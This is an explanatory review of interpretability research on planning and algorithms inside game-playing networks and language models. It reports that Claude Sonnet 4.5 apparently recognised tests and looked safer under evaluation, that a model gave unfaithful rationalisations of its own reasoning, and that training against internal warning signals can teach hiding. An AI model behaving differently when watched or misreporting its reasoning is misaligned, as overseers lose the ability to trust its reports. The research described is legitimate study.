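Leela can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from every layer by passing its activations through the network's output part, a method called the *logit lens*. In many puzzles, the decoded move was the winning one at an intermediate layer but a different one at the final layer. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and found that the network still represented the future moves and that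 these still influenced its output.

The final layers made the network more cautious. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve sacrificing material, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same method raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

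The training objective did not cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so training on those positions would have reinforced the solution. The likelier explanation is that caution helps in most of the games Leela learned from, and Leela stays cautious in the rare positions where it doesn't help.

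Finding a planning algorithm in the Sokoban network doesn't guarantee that the plan determines the move. The FAR.AI team has stronger evidence than most that it does, because editing the box channels usually changed the move. But they can't tell how many edits failed because another part of the network overrode the plan.

The evidence for Go is weaker. Sandmann and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Haoxing Du applied the logit lens to Leela Zero, a superhuman Go program, but the study measured only how much the layers' predictions differed.

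### Why capable agents should know how their world works

There is also a theoretical argument that model-free training should produce something like a world model, whatever the architecture. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

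The agent in the theorem receives a goal as an instruction. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of stages is its *depth*, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

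√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.0105 at depth 5,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails often.

The proof shows how to infer a probability from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim for either at most six successes or more than six. If it chooses more than six, but chooses at most seven over more than seven, the probability must be about 0.7.

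The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, but in Sokoban one bad push can make most states permanently unreachable. It also assumes that the agent accepts many different goals, but this network takes in only the board.

The theorem also concerns the information in the agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy it as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues show that the information must be there, but not that the network searches or has a separate part that predicts the next state. Determining whether it does still requires probing the network and examining its weights.

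Finally, agents with modest abilities may need only a very limited model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it does so perfectly. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A capable agent's model can also lack rare transitions.

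Two papers bring the result closer to real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole environment, and shows that less general agents must have a model too. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent at everything in a large world, so an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions on which it performs well. It also gives a procedure for finding those transitions from outside the agent. Such a partial model is closer than a complete one to the transition model in the Sokoban network's kernels.

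### The networks compared

| Network | Training | What researchers found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | reward | routes grown from both ends, with backtracking and competition | strong for single-box routes: weights and edits |
| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), Sokoban | reward | a stored plan that improves with time | moderate: probes and edits, no weights |
| DRC(1,1), Sokoban | reward | a short-range plan | limited: probes |
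| ResNets, Sokoban | reward | a plan built up from layer to layer | moderate for the plan, weak for bidirectional search |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | reward | short paths toward pills and ghosts | weak: probes only |
| Maze policy | reward | the position of the goal, but no route-finding algorithm | strong for the goal: swaps and edits |
| Tree-searching transformer | reward | depth-first search with backtracking | a mathematical proof for a small, simplified network |
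| Navigation transformer | supervised examples | a strategy that matches no standard method | moderate: analysis of one type of model |
| Recurrent maze network | labelled solutions | dead-end filling | weak: images of the output |
| Leela's policy network | results of explicit search | look-ahead of a few moves, algorithm unknown | strong for look-ahead, moderate for comparing lines |

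## What changes in large language models

Every network compared so far plays on a board or finds its way through a maze or a tree. A large language model instead takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The FAR.AI team hopes that researchers will one day find and correct the goals of agents built on such models. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how much the team's success with Sokoban was due to their choice of puzzle and network.

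### What made Sokoban tractable

Taufeeque and colleagues believe that nobody has described a network as complex as the Sokoban network in more detail. They grant that language models are more complex, but argue that the algorithms researchers have explained inside them are simpler than the Sokoban network's.

Each channel lines up with the board, so the team could see it activate along a box's route. A language model has a long list of numbers for every token, and none of them stands for a place. If the model is planning the word that will end the next line, that word doesn't yet have a position where a researcher could look for it.

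Sokoban's rules and the network's 3×3 kernels are also local, so the weights show where a signal goes next. In a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and the text affects which tokens a head draws on, so the weights alone don't show where a signal goes.

Planned moves also differ in only three ways, which are their direction (one of four), whether they belong to a box or the player, and whether they come sooner or later. These distinctions were enough to label 67 of the 96 channels, including the ones that mix several directions. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model has to represent.

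Finally, a small team can inspect 96 channels by eye. The nearest equivalent for a language model is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which uses 30 million units to describe one of the company's smaller models. At one minute per unit, labelling them by hand would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

The units to interpret are harder to find in a language model, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often interpret *features* computed by a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. The FAR.AI team did not need this step for Sokoban, but it is hard to avoid for language models, and it makes the explanation depend on an approximation of the original network.

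Language models are also trained differently, mostly by predicting the next token of existing text, with reinforcement learning added afterwards. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest that next-token prediction puts less pressure on a model to plan. If the training text contains "is an accountant" and the model wrongly predicts "a" after "is", the text still continues with "an", so the mistake doesn't change what the model sees next. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box too early has to continue from the resulting position. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models trained by reward on their own outputs face more pressure to plan, because their mistakes also affect what follows.

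### One graph for each prompt

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a set of features, which people can often label, to replace its neurons. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features raised the activity of which others on the way to the answer. They removed the graph's unimportant parts and grouped similar features. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

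For example, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The researchers found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

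Their clearest evidence of planning comes from rhymes. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before it wrote the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

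This resembles the Sokoban network in some ways. Two candidates are active together, one usually wins, and the chosen goal influences the steps toward it. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model sometimes doesn't plan or whether their features missed the plan. They also didn't show how the model compares "rabbit" with "habit", a step that winner-takes-all explains in Sokoban.

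The team says the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those. Even for these prompts, the explanations capture only a small part of what the model computes. Each graph includes *error nodes*, which represent the difference between the replacement model and the real one and can't be interpreted. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head drew on one token and not another. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seems to work by changing which tokens the heads attend to, and the method can't trace it.

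Both the error nodes and the attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt, so a graph is valid only for the prompt it came from. For example, a graph for one couplet can only suggest what happens in the next. Taufeeque and colleagues see this as the main difference from their own work, because an explanation based on weights applies to every board.

Some features do recur across prompts, though. To add 36 and 59, the model uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998,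 because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Since the feature works the same way in a sum and in a citation, it is closer to a general procedure than a graph of a single prompt can show.

### Addition: one algorithm or many rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The model never carried a 1, so this isn't the familiar algorithm taught in school, but each pathway is easy to follow.

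Researchers disagree about what to call such a method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on the four basic operations. They first searched for the circuit that does the work and measured its *faithfulness*:

F = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

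"Nothing" means that every part of the model is set to its average activation, and the score measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer. For example, if the full model scores 1, the model with nothing scores 0.2 and the circuit alone scores 0.968, then F is 0.96, which was the average across the four operations.

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of these responded to simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the scores of 158 and nearby numbers, and other neurons with different patterns narrowed the choice down.

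Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compared each important neuron with a list of such patterns. It counted a match if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit the pattern. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could match more than one pattern, both of which make a high percentage easier to reach. They also found the same mechanism early in training, so it did not replace an earlier method.

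Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, analysed three mid-sized models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and found an algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a helix:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

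To add two numbers, such as 36 and 59, the model turns each circle like a clock dial. On the dial with ten positions, it starts at 6 and turns nine positions, ending at 5. On the dial with a hundred positions, it ends at 95. The straight-line part distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle the large dial and the line would be enough, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the large dial. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-position dial, so the smaller dials presumably protect against small errors.

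"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a helix that represents the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with the ones their formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table compares this with inserting the model's real activations, and with a fit by *principal components*, the directions in which the activations vary most.

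| Task | Real activations | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations. It does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways the formula misses. As a control, the researchers fitted a helix to the same numbers in shuffled order, and it had no causal effect. The formula is therefore not so flexible that it would fit any data, which is the usual worry when researchers transform activations before interpreting them.

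The two accounts contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could use the straight-line part of the helix, and one that responds when both numbers are odd could use the circle with two positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also models the inputs of individual neurons well. Researchers still dispute whether neurons that each respond to one arc of a circle carry out one algorithm or many rules. As with group multiplication, more than one description may fit the same network.

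The models' mistakes are evidence that they don't add by a textbook procedure. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 98.0% right and GPT-J got 80.5%. A program with a rule for carrying digits would get every sum right, while a method that rotates imprecise representations of the numbers would sometimes confuse close answers such as 94 and 95.

Longer sums are a harder test. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which studies how a Llama model adds multi-digit numbers, cites earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers to a + b and b + a. The first failure is weak evidence about the method, since a model that stores numbers on dials would have no dial for a new symbol. The second is harder to reconcile with the clock, which treats both numbers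 alike.

### Planning a single word

Several teams have tested whether what Lindsey and colleagues found in one Anthropic model also holds in open models, where anyone can repeat the experiments. They mostly agree that planning has two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also affects the words leading up to the later word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two similar conditions.

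Hanna and Ameisen explain why both are needed. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from giving the right answer. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the model didn't choose that word because of Austin. Decoding a future word from the activations is even weaker evidence of planning, because future tokens can be easy to predict without a plan, as when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

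Their simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". They tested models from Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and among the models in between, larger ones did better.

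The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped in cases the models had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. The interventions also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often fail without them. These models seem to have the mechanism but activate it too rarely.

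Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen gave each model 985 first lines and had it write the second line of each couplet. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly showed little sign of planning when it began the line. Near the end of the line, features that detect the end of a line of verse caused attention heads to retrieve the previous line's rhyme sound, so the model could rhyme without planning ahead.

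Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme sound on the first line and injected another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new line and asked the steered model to complete either that line or the original one. The model reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the earlier words in the new line had not made that rhyme any easier to reach. They conclude that planning in these models is "piecemeal", with separate mechanisms for separate tasks.

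In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations over 85 lines ending in each sound and took the difference between the two averages. Adding one and a half times this difference to the activations at a single token changed the rhyme of the next line. In one example, a model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

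In a test of backward planning, each model had to supply the last word of the second line, given the rest of that line but not the first line. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict.

These results are weaker evidence of planning than they appear. The steering worked consistently on the last word of the first line. If a model attends to that word when it reaches the end of the next line, as the Qwen-3 models do, changing the word will change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. The completion test is more informative, but a model could pass it by choosing a phrase such as "in the golden" just before the end. Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of this in their larger models, for example a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They call this local planning, which covers a short phrase rather than a whole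 line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested directly whether models use a plan formed at the line break or look back at the rhyme word. They studied open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the activations on the line break, and the signal was stronger in the larger models of each family. The rhyme word came eight tokens later on average. On ordinary text, the same kind of probe did no better at that distance than guessing from how common each word is.

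They then replaced the activations on the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights switched to the other rhyme, in 63% of completions when they edited layer 33. The edit had almost no effect on the other models, though the probes had found the information there. Editing the activations on the rhyme word itself did affect those models, and in the largest of them it worked at every layer the researchers tried.

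In the Gemma model, the researchers traced the effect to five attention heads that pass the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. Replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, or 57% in a stricter version of the test. The estimates come from only five pairs of poems, and the results for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. But the difference between Gemma and the other models is large enough to hold despite the small sample and the variation between pairs.

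Among the language models that can rhyme, one forms a usable plan at the line break and most apparently do not. The mechanisms were more uniform across the DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban, but those networks shared a design and a game, while the language models differ in design, size and training data.

The planning found so far in language models is also short-range. Rhyming a couplet requires planning one sound about eight tokens ahead, whereas the Sokoban map covers a whole game. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the information two models hold about future tokens falls sharply with distance and rises as the sequence gets longer. The rise may mean that the models commit to a plan, but it could also occur because longer sequences are easier to predict.

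### What reward training adds

The Sokoban network started from random weights, so all its mechanisms came from reinforcement learning. A language model has already learned to predict text before reward training begins, so a mechanism found afterwards may predate that training.

The best small-scale evidence suggests that much of what a language model uses after reward training was already present before it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights as they were trained by reward to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The training neither added nor removed information about concepts in the game. It changed which features dominated in the middle layers, and the models improved by making more use of cues in the prompt. The study measured the models only at intervals during training and at selected layers, so it would have missed a mechanism that appears only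 while a model writes out its reasoning. This is a serious gap because reward training seems to help most with written reasoning.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines such reasoning directly. The researchers used the recipe behind DeepSeek R1, a model known for its long written reasoning, to train a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward training made the model's output always follow the same structure. This structure was similar to the fixed board in Sokoban, since the researchers knew where in the text the model would check its answer.

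The researchers found weights that represent words such as "success" and "incorrect", and attention heads that attend to the preceding tokens. Turning off as few as three of these heads disabled the model's checking. The researchers describe the heads as a necessary part of what may be a larger circuit. Similar components exist in the model before reward training and in the general R1 model, which fits the Tic-Tac-Toe result. Reward training may mainly make a model use parts it already had.

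For larger reasoning models, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared the path of a model's activations during reasoning with what the model wrote. On programming problems, the shape of the path varied with how often the model changed strategy or expressed uncertainty. For Phi-4-Reasoning, checking answers mattered most instead. The study doesn't explain what causes these differences, so it is closer to the early behavioural work on Sokoban than to identifying an algorithm.

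Route-finding allows a more direct comparison with Sokoban. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained language models to find shortest paths on artificial maps. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on paths longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend this limit. Giving the models more computation at inference time improved their results in general but didn't fix the failures on longer paths.

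The Sokoban network failed in a similar way on long zig-zag levels, and the team repaired it by using the explanation to find which weights to scale up. Tong and colleagues attribute their models' failures to "recursive instability", meaning that a step becomes unreliable when repeated many times. Repairing that by changing a few weights would require finding the weights that carry out the step.

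### Why written reasoning doesn't settle it

A language model can explain its answers in words, which the Sokoban network can't. But the explanation is another output of the network, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer, so reading it doesn't replace examining the weights.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the same sum contained the rough estimate and the last-digit table but no carrying. The team's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from what people have written about it, and learned to add by a separate process.

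In other cases the model starts from an answer and writes steps to fit it. When someone suggested an answer to a maths problem, the model worked backward from it and invented an intermediate result that would lead there, but its written reasoning looked like a forward calculation. Maar and colleagues note that research from 2025 found that newer reasoning models also produce such rationalisations.

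A model's written reasoning is still informative. On a long problem, a model may need to write down intermediate results because it can't hold them all internally, which makes the text part of the computation. For example, the heads that Lee and colleagues found work on tokens the model has written. But the text doesn't show how the model gets from one written step to the next, or which steps it could have skipped. To learn that, researchers need internal evidence like that from the Sokoban work.

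### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the goal of understanding networks fully. He compares other approaches to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong. He argues that full understanding matters most for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is hiding its aims. He also expects deeper understanding to carry over to future systems that differ from today's, while methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

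As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's recent circuits with a well-known one from 2022 that explained how a small language model picks the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, so at least 1,500 channels, and left out the ordinary neurons. The recent circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

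However, they come from new models that the researchers trained to have few connections, not from existing ones. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, and imagines an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model from 2018, as a next step. He also reports that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. He thinks this gives the field a clear way to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field is from complete explanations, even of small models.

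One reply to Gao questions whether the goal is coherent. The commenter argued that nobody can fully understand a model, if that means being able to answer any question about it, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold. Even one reliable answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the result. In practice, models also have parts that compensate when researchers remove others. The five heads in the Gemma model, none of which had a measurable effect alone, are a mild example of why testing parts one by one is not enough. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it only means getting more reliable answers.

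Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" and proposed choosing concrete safety problems and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures, such as how accurately the features reproduce a model's activations, without learning whether the features were useful. When the team tested the features on tasks, the results were often poor. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly didn't.

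In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an Anthropic project as a good example of how simple techniques can beat complex ones. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represents this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, revealing a problem that the tests had missed.

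That experiment changed a model's behaviour without identifying the procedure the model uses to recognise a test or decide what to do about it. Similarly, the Sokoban probes of 2024 could be used to steer a box without showing how the network had built its route. The pragmatic approach may be the better use of researchers' time, even if it leaves open whether the learned mechanisms can be understood as familiar algorithms.

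Nanda's team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised the position more bluntly, saying the most ambitious version is "probably dead". A commenter on Gao's post defended the ambitious approach, arguing that practical methods are limited because training against a warning signal found inside a model teaches the model to hide it. Understanding the cause, on this view, might let researchers correct the problem itself.

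Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that short explanations of large models exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare a neural network to the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should likewise study a model's large-scale patterns of activity. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, about a paragraph. If a kilobyte were enough, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary that short would also leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

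The essay supports this with examples from interpretability research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts they had identified explained less of the model's performance. DeepMind has since scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders.

The Sokoban network is a small test of the argument about size, with mixed results. Its weights take up about five megabytes, but a paragraph on how paths start, grow, retreat and compete was enough to guide the repair for larger boards. That paragraph describes the general pattern but not the unusual cases, and it can't predict the order in which the agent will push the boxes.

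Explaining one ability briefly is also much easier than explaining a whole model briefly. A language model stores information about state capitals, rhymes, journals and thousands of other subjects, which could not all fit in a paragraph, but an explanation of how it adds two numbers might fit on a page. Results so far are mixed even for single abilities. Addition has two careful accounts, each of them readable, while the mechanisms for writing couplets vary between models. Lindsey and colleagues, who are among the most successful at this work, said their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

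*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, lists cases in which understanding models led to better ones. For instance, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. These useful results came from partial explanations, so they support Nanda's position at least as much as Gao's.

Automation could help, since the labour of inspecting units is one of the main obstacles. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits inside another network. Simpler automation is already routine. Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort neurons, and the FAR.AI team used one to label channels.

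Labelling is the easier part to automate. Labels alone didn't show the FAR.AI team how a path grows, so an automated researcher would also have to propose and run experiments on the weights. It would produce explanations faster than people can check them, and several may fit equally well, so the choice of test matters more than the speed of the search. Causal scrubbing, or testing predictions on unfamiliar inputs, would be stricter than judging whether a label is plausible, and a program could apply either test to every explanation.
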